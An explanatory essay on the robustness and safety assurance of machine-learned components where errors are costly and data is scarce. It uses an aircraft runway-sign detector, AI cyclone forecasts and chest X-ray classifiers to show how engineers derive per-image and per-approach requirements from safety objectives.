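# Runtime robustness of AI components in high-risk, low-data applications

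## AI components where errors are costly and data is sparse

In a larger system, an AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It includes the trained model and the surrounding code that prepares the model's inputs and turns its raw outputs into something the rest of the system can use. Pai (2025) draws the boundary this way for aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Safety engineers set one limit on failures for the whole component, and the surrounding code helps determine whether the component stays within it. For example, a model that misses a runway sign in one image may do no harm if later code combines several images before deciding.

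Such a component usually receives input from sensors, such as a camera or an X-ray machine, and sends its output either to an actuator (a device that acts on the physical world, such as a brake) or to a person who uses it to make a decision.

A use of AI is high-risk when an error can cause death, injury or comparable loss. Engineers more often call such uses "safety-critical", a term that the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies to systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. The EU AI Act defines "high-risk" as a legal category with different boundaries. In the engineering sense, the term describes how a model is used, not the model itself. For example, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) presents a design for an aircraft system that reads airport signs. If the system only advises the pilot, it falls under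 level D of aviation's design assurance scale, because its failure would have minor effects. A version that feeds fully autonomous taxiing needs level B or A, the two strictest.

Runtime is the period when the system is in use, as opposed to design time, when engineers build and test it. Most components in high-risk uses stop learning before runtime begins. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, assumes a frozen model throughout, because justifying a model that keeps learning would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. A frozen model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. However, its inputs change at runtime, and nobody supplies the right answers for comparison.

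### Three shortages

An application is low-data when developers have too few examples of the relevant conditions to train the component well, test it well, or both. This definition covers three different shortages, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Developers may have few examples to train on. Experts must spend time labelling medical images, and some phenomena have a short written record. The main world archive of tropical cyclones holds nearly 5,000 storms, about 10 megabytes of data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained on this archive alongside some 20 terabytes of gridded weather data.

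A large dataset can still contain very few examples of the rare conditions in which errors do the most harm. A hospital may see a given unusual presentation once or twice in its history, according to *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026), and unusual cases cannot usefully be pooled, because odd anatomy after surgery looks nothing like the output of an unfamiliar scanner setting. Developers can give the rare examples more weight in training, but this cannot create variety that those examples lack, as the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out.

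Testers may observe too few failures to learn from. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports a small trial on rare neurological diseases in which the classifier labelled all 40 test images of each disease correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on each disease extends down to about 91%, so the result is compatible with an error on roughly one image in eleven. The real uncertainty may be larger, since several images could have come from the same patient.

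Large pretrained models have eased the shortage of training examples. Developers first train a model on a very large general collection of mostly unlabelled data, for instance by hiding part of each image and training the model to fill it in. They then adapt it to a particular task with a small labelled set. The review *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) treats this approach as a natural fit for rare diseases. RayDINO, the pretrained chest X-ray model in *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, clearly beat its rivals on conditions present in fewer than 1% of images. It scored 0.227 on these conditions and 0.570 on common ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about the frequency of the condition, so below 0.01 for the rare ones. Its score on rare conditions is well above chance but still too low for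 a hospital to rely on the model unaided.

Pretraining does much less for the other shortages. Adaptation reuses what the model learned from earlier data, so it does not help if that data contained neither the rare disease nor anything resembling it. Pretraining also does not add test cases. A hospital with twelve confirmed scans of a disease still has only twelve to test on. Pretraining makes testing harder in one respect, because it is difficult to determine which conditions a very broad training set covers, as the National Academies committee observes.

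### Three cases

The runway-sign detector in Pai's paper uses a camera on the nose side of a taxiing aircraft to film the way ahead. A neural network looks for No Entry signs in each image, and post-processing confirms a sign when the network has found it in enough of twelve successive images. The braking controller then alerts the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert. The alert has to come early enough for an aircraft moving at up to 30 knots to stop, with three seconds allowed for the pilot to react. The pilot is watching for the same signs and remains the main barrier against a wrong turn, so the safety analysis classes a failed alert as minor. Even so, Pai calculates that engineers need more than 26,000 independent and representative images to check the network's error rate closely enough.

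In the storm case, an AI model trained on past weather predicts the weather for the coming days, and human forecasters use its predictions when they issue warnings. The model may fail on a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015 after removing, roughly, every sample with a cyclone of Category 3 or above, and then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms. It forecast much weaker storms than occurred, and nothing in its output indicated an error. On ordinary weather it scored about as well as a version trained on the full data, so a standard test would have missed the defect. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast strong storms there with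 some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

Storm forecasting has improved a good deal since FourCastNet. The model that Alet and colleagues built predicts cyclone track and intensity about a day further ahead, on average, than leading operational models do at the same accuracy. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems that issue many possible forecasts at once kept their lead over the main European physics-based system for heat and cold beyond the local records of 1979 to 2021. For wind, the lead shrank as speeds exceeded the record by more. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with the same physics-based system on 178 cyclones. AI predicted the track better for most storms, but leading AI models still understated peak winds. None of these teams withheld the strongest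 cyclones from training, so the experiment by Sun and colleagues remains the most direct test of how a model handles storms stronger than those in its training data.

The medical case is a classifier that reads chest X-rays and passes its findings to a radiologist. Most of its inputs are normal or show something common. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on X-rays from several centres, grouped diseases by frequency, down to those in fewer than one image in a thousand, and the competing teams' models performed noticeably worse on rare diseases. A classifier cannot identify a disease that is missing from its fixed list of answers, and its stated confidence may or may not be low when this happens. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested three kinds of model on scans from outside their training set.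 In the cases where they failed completely, two of the models had an average confidence of 0.41 to 0.46, while the third had an average of about 0.98.

### Why assurance of ordinary software does not carry over

Assurance means justifying confidence in a system before people depend on it, and it has an excellent record in conventional engineering. According to figures the National Academies committee cites, a person who took one commercial jet flight every day at the 2022 accident rate could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

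Much of this work follows the V-model, a V-shaped development plan. Engineers work down the left side, identifying hazards, writing requirements for the system and dividing them into requirements for each part. They build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing each part and then the whole system against the matching requirements. In aviation, software must be developed more rigorously the more harm a fault could do. Pai explains that aviation's guidelines deliberately omit any figure for the probability of software failure and focus on finding and correcting developers' mistakes.

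A conventional part has a written functional specification. The National Academies committee writes that a learned part has a set of training examples instead, and that this set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the model behaves sensibly between the examples. The Adelard consultants explain that if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably do without a learned component. Requirements for learned components get about as exact as "Identify the people in this image."

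Code review is of little help with a neural network. A reviewer can read an ordinary program line by line and ask which requirement each line serves. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and a reviewer can't match any of them to a requirement or find a gap in the training data by reading them.

Developers can still test a learned model, but each test proves less than a test of ordinary code, where a result for one input often holds for similar inputs. A learned model's output can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so a pass on one image is weak evidence that the model will handle a similar one correctly. Mathematical proof could in principle cover the inputs that tests miss, but at the end of 2024 the National Academies committee judged that proof methods for neural networks were orders of magnitude behind the perception models then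 in use. Errors are also harder to fix than in ordinary code, where a programmer can often correct a fault in one place. Retraining a model to correct one error may alter its answers everywhere, so the developer has to repeat all the tests.

Pai proposes that engineers treat a frozen model's wrong answers as random failures and estimate their probability. They can do this because, although the model is wrong on the same inputs every time, those inputs occur with a certain frequency in use. This gives the component a failure probability, which aviation has never required of software. It also makes the argument depend on representative data, which a low-data application by definition lacks.

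The objection most relevant to low-data uses is that training normally minimises the average error over the whole dataset, which a model can lower by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones. Such a model can perform poorly when the mix of cases changes, as when a hospital with different patients adopts a model trained at a university hospital. The National Academies committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events.

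The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough because accuracy is measured per image, while aviation sets its limits per flight hour, and the limit for a minor failure such as the runway alert is a looser one in a thousand. Still, a classifier with a hundredth as many errors would miss the one-in-a-billion baseline by about five orders of magnitude, and the committee does not expect learning methods alone to close the gap.

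It proposes dividing the intended conditions of use into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each according to the harm at stake, and collecting data until the component meets every target. A separate team would gather the test data. Where data is plentiful, this convincingly addresses the problem of averages. Where data is sparse, the scenario with the strictest target often has the fewest examples, and a separate test set leaves even fewer for training. Simulation can add examples, but it introduces a mismatch between simulated and real conditions. Much of the burden of managing errors therefore shifts from the component to the system around it.

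### How the parts of a safety argument fit together

Engineers start from a safety objective, the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event, and derive requirements for how often the component may fail and in what conditions. The evidence that the component meets these requirements is mostly test results, and a small test set can support only a modest claim. Where the evidence falls short, engineers can add a monitor, a separate function that checks the component during use and raises an alarm. The larger the shortfall, the better the monitor has to be. The monitor also needs its own evidence, which is hard to get for novel inputs because no detector catches all of them. An alarm is useful only if the system has a fallback, meaning something acceptable to do without the component's output, and enough time to do it. The aircraft can stop, the forecaster can turn to a physics-based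 model, and the radiologist can read the X-ray unaided. Fallbacks can also fail, and a monitor with many false alarms will overload them. The assurance case is the structured argument that ties these claims to their evidence and concludes that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If engineers retrain the model, or the aircraft starts flying to airports with different signs, they have to recheck the whole argument and its evidence.

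## How robustness differs from accuracy, reliability and safety

Robustness means keeping a required level of performance when inputs or conditions differ from those in development. A claim of robustness is too vague to test unless it specifies the changes it covers, the measure of performance and the required level. For example, engineers can test the claim that a detector misses at most 10% of No Entry signs at any airport on a given list, by day or at dusk, in dry weather or light rain.

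Let T be the set of changes and E(t) the model's error rate under a change t. The model is robust over T at level ε if E(t) ≤ ε for every t in T. This is a worst-case definition. A benchmark that reports the average of E(t) is less strict, because good results in rain can offset bad results in fog.

The definition of robustness concerns how well a model performs rather than how steady its output is, because a model that answers "no sign" to every image never changes its answer but is useless.

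### Four sets of changes

Small perturbations, such as sensor noise, slight blur or a brighter exposure, leave the scene and the right answer unchanged. Developers can simulate as many of them as they like, even with only twelve scans of a disease, so this is the easiest kind of robustness to test. These tests reveal little about how the model handles a new patient whose disease looks different from those scans.

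Adversarial changes may be just as small, but an attacker searches for the pattern that does the most damage, which random noise rarely produces. The National Academies committee notes that researchers have also fooled vision systems in the physical world with stickers. Mathematical methods can certify that a model withstands some attacks, such as those that keep the total change to the pixels below a set size, but the committee found these classes of attack very restrictive. On RobustBench, an established test, the best models the committee reviewed got little more than 70% of images right under attack. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that machine-learning researchers treat resistance to attack as a kind of robustness, while the Act classes it as cybersecurity.

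Natural shifts are the everyday form of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used and the data the component receives in use. They happen without an attacker and within the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. They can result from training data that covers too little of the domain, simulated training data or a changing mix of cases. Nolte and colleagues add the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which changes how every image looks. They also describe feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. An input can therefore be well within the stated domain and still be unlike anything in the training set.

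The developer has promised nothing about how the component performs outside its domain. For example, a classifier for adult chest X-rays may receive a child's, or a camera specified for clear weather may be used in a snowstorm. Good performance in such conditions is welcome but not required. Engineers can sensibly require the system to recognise these conditions and stop relying on the component.

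Robustness to one set of perturbations does not carry over to another, and training for it can cause other errors. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) analyses a method that forces a network to give the same answer throughout a region around each training example. It predicts that the extra errors will tend to gather near the edges of those regions, and that the method can produce both brief and persistent errors. A robot that acts on the network's output could therefore behave unsafely, even though the training made the network more resistant to small perturbations.

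### Accuracy, reliability and the other neighbours

Accuracy is the share of right answers on a particular test set. Reliability is measured by the probability of failure under a stated pattern of use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines this probability by adding up how often each input that the network gets wrong occurs in operation. An unreliable component can therefore have high accuracy if the mix of inputs in the test set differs from the mix that occurs in operation.

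An invented example shows how reliability differs from robustness. Suppose a runway-sign detector misses 5% of signs in clear images and 60% in fog. If 1% of an airport's taxi runs take place in fog, the detector misses about 5.6% of signs per image there, which is within the 10% limit that Pai sets for the detector in his paper. At an airport with fog on 20% of runs, it misses 16% and exceeds the limit. The detector is equally fragile in fog at both airports, but it is less reliable at the second because fog is more common there.

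Even at the clearer airport, the average is misleading because misses cluster in fog. The post-processing in Pai's design confirms a sign after six detections in twelve images. In clear weather, this detector would almost always make six detections. In fog, it would fall short about two times in three, assuming each image is independent. Overall, confirmation would fail in roughly one taxi run in 150, against Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000. The detector meets its per-image requirement on average, but its failure rate is more than thirty times the safety limit, almost entirely because it is not robust to fog.

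A detector can also be robust over the stated set of conditions but unreliable in use. For example, it may meet its limit in every listed kind of weather but still fail often because service vehicles at one airport keep parking in front of the signs, a condition missing from the list.

Generalization usually means performing well on new inputs from the same source as the training data. A classifier that generalizes to new patients at its own hospital may still fail when the hospital replaces its scanner. Developers often report the generalization gap, which is the error on new data minus the error on training data. A small gap doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model with a 30% error rate on both has no gap. Pai uses "generalization error" more broadly to mean the probability of failure over all inputs the component receives in use, which is the same quantity as reliability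 for a right-or-wrong task.

Resilience is the ability to carry on or recover after something has gone wrong, and it is generally a property of the whole system. A taxiing aircraft whose detector fails in fog is resilient if it stops and continues when the fog clears. A detector that copes with any weather is not resilient if one corrupted video frame disables it until an engineer arrives.

Safety is also a property of the system, and it concerns harm. A parked aircraft with a broken sign detector is safe, and a taxiing aircraft with a mediocre detector and an attentive pilot is mostly safe. But a detector that finds every sign in all weathers can still be part of an unsafe system if the alert comes when the aircraft is too close to stop.

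### Storms withheld from training

The FourCastNet experiment by Sun and colleagues is a useful test of these distinctions, because the experimenters controlled exactly what was missing. They call the missing storms gray swans, meaning events that are physically possible but absent from the record. They measured storm strength by air pressure at sea level, which falls as a cyclone strengthens, and made five training sets out of the weather record:

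- the complete record;
- the record without any sample in which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm, which removed a quarter of the data;
- a control of the same reduced size that kept all the strong storms and lost other samples at random;
- two sets without strong storms in just one basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

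Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model on each set, 25 in all. The test storms came from 2018 to 2023 and had pressures below 970 hectopascals, which the team counted as Category 5. Each copy ran every storm from 51 slightly different starting points.

The forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 were typical of the results. Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the complete and control sets took Lee below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. The models trained without strong storms kept it above 980 for the whole five days, which would have meant a moderate Category 3 storm. When Sun and colleagues started these models from a storm that was already very strong, the models forecast that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. The control models did about as well as the fully trained ones, so the smaller training set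 cannot explain the failure.

The models trained without strong storms still predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the others did. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare. On the same 20 storms, a model was therefore robust when judged by position but not by strength. A forecaster who read only "robust to unseen Category 5 storms" would not know whether to trust the model's forecasts of position or of strength.

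The experiment also shows how hard it is to describe the set of changes correctly. Pressures below 988 hectopascals were common in the reduced training set because storms outside the tropics often reach them. These examples did not help, since those storms draw their energy from a different process and their winds relate to pressure differently. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast strengthening for all 13 tested storms there, and on 3 of them did about as well as the fully trained models. The models needed training examples of storms that worked the same way, even if those storms came from another ocean, and low pressure alone was not enough.

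Sun and colleagues tested one model, partly because training it took little computing power, and expected the result to apply to others that learn in a similar way. They doubted that adding physical laws would solve the problem, because even the fully trained models broke a basic balance between wind and pressure near the centre of the storm, yet still forecast strong storms much better.

### What newer weather models change

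Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, asked a similar question without retraining any models. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a point on land broke the local record for that month set between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone. Three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, were mostly more accurate than the main European physics-based model across all weather, but less accurate on the records at almost every forecast length. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling.

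Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that reading. These three models issue a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a tester then selects only the days that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low, and the shortfall will grow with the extremity of the day. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this and repeated the comparison on cases selected because the forecast, not the observation, broke the record. The physics-based model still won. But Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the ranking of single-forecast models can reverse when the tester changes only the dataset used as the true weather. The evidence of a hard ceiling in these models is therefore weaker than it first appeared.

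AI systems that issue many possible forecasts at once do not show the ceiling in temperature. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that these systems' lead over the physics-based system on record heat grew as records were broken by larger margins, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on record heat.

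This does not invalidate the cyclone experiment, because a local record need not be new to the model. A temperature of 40 °C may break the record in one town and be ordinary in another whose weather is in the training data. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar past extremes in other regions made this possible. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* studies the same rainfall. Translocation means that a model applies what it learned from an extreme in one region to another region, much as FourCastNet did across oceans.

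*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closer to testing a model on conditions it has not seen. It describes StormGen, a rainfall model that generates artificial storms. StormGen's developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows in their record, including Hurricane Harvey, using a rule they had fixed beforehand. StormGen still produced many storms in the excluded range, which is good evidence that a learned model can go beyond its most extreme examples. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the developers set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to find out whether one is coming.

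The choice of performance measure still matters with the newest cyclone models. Chalumeau and colleagues compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3 in the areas around storms. GenCast scored 3 to 5% better across several weather variables for most of the first nine days of the forecast, but it understated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did during the first six days. They also found that, even after later training on sharper data, the newer models produced intensities close to those in the older record they first trained on, which itself understates cyclone winds.

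Alet and colleagues overcame this weakness by including the archive of observed cyclones in their training data. Supplying these missing examples produced a large practical gain. Their average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble, and their three-day wind forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of the specialised US hurricane model.

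### Easy questions, slightly changed

Weather models fail on extraordinary events, but general-purpose AI models also fail on small changes to easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

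The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, when Kelly and colleagues counted a success only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. They solved every family when any success in four tries counted, so they could solve the problems, but not consistently. Across all 18 models, the difference between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

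Some of the drop would occur even if the question never changed. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The strict score therefore reflects both reliability and robustness. Failure on a repeat of the same question is a matter of reliability, because these models choose their words partly at random, while failure on a variant is a lack of robustness to a small natural change. Repeats would be pointless for a frozen runway detector, so only the variants would be a useful test.

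The scores are not failure rates for ordinary use either. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which weights the exam towards known weak spots but is reasonable for a stress test. The most relevant result for components that read camera images or X-rays is that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. The study tested general models, so its numbers do not transfer to specialised detectors, but its method does. A tester with twelve scans of a rare disease can at least make careful variants of each and count a scan as passed only if the classifier gets every variant right.

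### Robustness as a defect in the requirements

In conventional aircraft software, a program that fails on an unusual input has a fault in its requirements, which should have specified how to handle that input. Pai proposes treating learned models the same way. He attributes a model's failures on perturbed or abnormal inputs to engineers inadequately defining its operational design domain and how often each kind of input occurs within it. That definition should include unusual and limiting inputs from the start. Robustness would then be part of performance over a properly defined domain rather than a separate property to test at the end.

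Pai splits the model's error into two parts, R = R(r) + R(g), where R(r) is the error due to a lack of robustness and R(g) is the error due to poor generalization to ordinary new inputs. The total must stay below the limit derived from the safety objective. He leaves the exact measure of R(r) to future work but suggests using the frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failure.

This approach lets engineers manage both kinds of failure within one budget, using measures they already have. In the fog example, if fog counts as abnormal, R(r) at the clearer airport is 0.6 of the 5.6 percentage points of error, or about a tenth. Yet fog causes nearly all the failed confirmations. A budget for total error alone would allow these dangerous errors, so engineers would also need a limit on R(r), preferably one for each abnormal condition.

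The cyclone experiment raises a harder problem. A forecaster can define the domain as all tropical cyclones up to the strongest that physics allows, but the data contain no storm that strong, and no one can estimate how often an event happens from a record that lacks it. Writing the requirement properly is valuable because it exposes this gap, but someone still has to fill it.

The National Academies committee calls many high-risk settings open worlds, in which a system will meet new objects, vehicles or diseases that no one can specify in advance, even while it operates within its domain. Pai's framework depends on some other part of the system ensuring that the component receives only the kinds of inputs its developers planned for. The committee argues that this other part will make mistakes too. A check for fog may rely on the same kind of imperfect vision as the sign detector. A check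 for novelty fails when the new thing differs in a way that never varied in the training data, because training did not push the network to represent that difference.

The strength of this objection depends on the application. International standards specify what a No Entry sign looks like, and an airline knows which airports it serves, so engineers on the runway case can come fairly close to a complete list. A radiology department cannot make a complete list because some diseases have not yet been described.

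## From a safety objective to requirements on the component

Engineers derive a component's requirements from the harm it could help to cause. They begin with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a function can fail and rates the worst credible effect of each. The rating determines the safety objective. In civil aviation, a failure with a minor effect, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may happen at most about once in a thousand flight hours.

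Engineers next draw a fault tree, a diagram with the harmful event at the top and the faults that could lead to it branching out below. Where any one of several faults is enough to cause the event, their probabilities roughly add up, so engineers divide the objective among them. The AI component's share becomes the component requirement. Engineers use it to work out how often the model inside the component may be wrong on a single input (the model metric) and what data they need to train the model and check that rate (the data requirement).

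*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) covers the runway-sign system. Pai corrected the paper's fault tree and extended the derivation to the model and its test data.

### The runway alert, step by step

The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the alert that should warn the crew of a No Entry sign. The causes below it are random hardware faults, a faulty warning display, and a braking controller that acts on a wrong output from the sign detector. The tree omits errors in ordinary software because aviation practice assigns them no probability. The same convention would exclude the detector's errors, but Pai adds them.

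He also separates two events that the earlier tree had merged. An alert can fail because equipment has broken down, or because the network did not recognise the sign even though the equipment was working. Hardware checks would not reveal the second kind of failure.

Pai keeps the earlier budget, under which missed signs may prevent the alert on at most 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two such signs, so he halves the figure and allows the component to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 taxi operations in 10,000. The design has a single chain of parts and no backup, which he argues makes the requirement on the component stricter than it would be in a redundant design.

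The number of images per decision, twelve, follows from how long the system has to find the sign before the aircraft must brake, and from how many images the network can process per second. Post-processing needs six detections, in any order, so confirmation fails when the network misses the sign seven times or more. If every image is an independent trial with the same miss rate p, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

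Pr(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed over i = 7, 8, …, 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. At p = 0.1 the sum is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. It reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires a per-image miss rate of at most 0.1.

Requiring only five detections instead would allow a miss rate of up to about 0.177, and requiring seven would lower that limit to about 0.087. A lower threshold also makes it easier for false detections to trigger an alert. The derivation puts no limit on false alerts, because it assumes that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that this assumption makes his requirements too optimistic.

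The last step is to find how many test images engineers need before they can rely on a measured miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a rate measured on N independent samples lies far from the true rate:

Pr(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ δ, where δ = 2e^(−2Nε²)

Pai sets the tolerance ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and sets δ at 0.001. The test then needs N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples, which is 26,393. A detector with a measured miss rate of 0.1 on this test very probably has a true miss rate below 0.112. At a miss rate of 0.112, the binomial formula gives about 1 failed confirmation in 10,000, which is half the limit.

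The margin greatly increases the number of samples needed, because N grows with the inverse square of ε. Using the whole gap of 0.024 as the tolerance would cut the number to about 6,600. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a conservative bound, since it holds for any distribution of the data, and Pai notes that other methods would require fewer samples. The usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 at his original tolerance. A hospital with twelve scans has far too few samples under any of these estimates.

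### When the images fail together

The weakest assumption in the runway calculation is that errors are independent from one image to the next, because successive images show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes a similar case from driving, where a black car absorbs the pulses of a laser scanner, so a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

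The table below keeps the per-image miss rate at 0.1 and changes only how many successive images share the same result.

| Images that succeed or fail together | Chance that confirmation fails | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (all independent) | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| Pairs | 0.0013 | 6 times |
| Groups of four | 0.028 | 140 times |
| All twelve | 0.1 | 500 times |

Linking each image to just one neighbour is enough to break the safety objective, and rare clustering can break it too. Suppose the results for the twelve images are independent on nearly every approach but identical on about one in 670, perhaps because the sun is low behind the sign. Those few approaches use up the rest of the budget.

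Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would make about 26,400 images, but they would not be independent, and Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples. Engineers would need something closer to one image from each of 26,393 separate approaches.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but he uses the binomial model only to specify the requirements. Engineers must use realistic, correlated sequences to verify that a detector meets them. He also argues that the requirements are valid. Random errors lie between two extremes, a model that gets every image in a sequence right and one that gets every image wrong. Requirements derived from the random case meet the objective by construction, so he concludes that any model testers have shown to do at least as well will also meet it.

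This argument holds for correlated failures only if "at least as well" includes Pai's first requirement, which limits failed confirmations to 2 per 10,000 taxi operations. This requirement is the safety objective, so a detector that meets it on realistic sequences is good enough however its errors cluster. Meeting the limits on the model's per-image miss rate does not guarantee that the detector meets this requirement. A detector that misses every image on one approach in ten, and none on the others, has a miss rate of exactly 0.1 but fails 500 times as often as the objective allows. The random case is therefore not the worst case for a detector with that miss rate.

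One of the ten requirements comes close to ruling out clusters of misses by capping the share of misses in a sequence at 0.187, one standard deviation above the expected share. If engineers apply the cap to every sequence, no approach may contain more than two misses, and even a detector with independent errors would break it on about one approach in nine. If they apply it to the average over many sequences, it is looser than the existing limit of 0.1.

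The team that trains the network can still use the per-image rate, because they can measure it after every change. For the safety argument, the requirement has to apply to whole approaches, and the test has to count them. Demonstrating the objective with 95% confidence would then take roughly 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

### Requirements on runs of errors

Several automotive engineers have written requirements that account for clustered errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software remembers a vehicle through short gaps in detection but drops it after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. The dangerous event is a run of misses, which an average miss rate does not describe. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*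 (2020) similarly found in simulation that how long the vehicle ahead stayed undetected affected collisions much more than how often the system detected it overall.

Two papers keep the binomial formula without assuming that all images are independent. *The missing link* (2021) splits the domain into conditions such as rain, treats errors as independent only within each condition, and uses a separate formula for each to link single-frame errors to dangerous sequences. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) instead lowers the assumed probability of detection to allow for correlation over time. Both methods need data to justify the split or the lower probability. For the runway detector, that means recordings of complete approaches in bad conditions, which are the scarcest kind of data.

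*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives a perception requirement from a safety objective for a car that keeps itself in its lane on a motorway. The objective is that the car leaves the safe area less than once in 100 million hours. The derived requirement is that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. The paper's template for a component requirement includes the context, condition, metric, threshold, number of inputs to measure over, probability of failure and confidence.

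The template is more convincing than the numbers the team put into it. To allow for errors that persist, they assume that the chance of another error grows by 5% with each frame in a run of errors, which limits errors to 2.7% of frames. Yet they require the model to reach an accuracy of only 0.889, which allows errors on 11.1% of frames. They justify the looser figure by safeguards elsewhere in the design and by validation results, but they do not show the calculation, so this adjustment by judgement is the weakest part of the link between the safety objective and the metric.

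The calculation also depends on exposure, because an error does harm only when there is something to hit. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates that 19.9% of severe perception errors would cause the vehicle to fail, so the perception system may make severe errors about five times as often as the vehicle may fail. Pai makes the same kind of adjustment in the opposite direction, halving the allowed error rate because there are two signs per flight.

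### Objectives that hide the rare case

Accounting for exposure gives patients with rare diseases less protection. Suppose a hospital sets an objective of at most one missed case per 100,000 X-rays and, for simplicity, ignores the radiologist. If a disease appears in one X-ray in a thousand, the classifier may miss 1% of cases. A classifier that never finds a disease that appears in only one X-ray in 100,000 meets the same objective. The hospital can avoid this by setting the objective per patient with the disease, but then it has to check the classifier on those patients, and it may have data from only a dozen.

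Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) deal with a similar problem in *CUBICS* by dividing the operational design domain into situations. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. For each one they keep a separate estimate of the failure probability and a measure of how little evidence supports it, u = W / (n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is normally 2 for a yes-or-no outcome. With no observations u is 1, with twelve it is 0.14, and with a thousand it is 0.002. They then weight the situations by how often each occurs to get an overall risk. Applied to an object detector trained on road footage, the method exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

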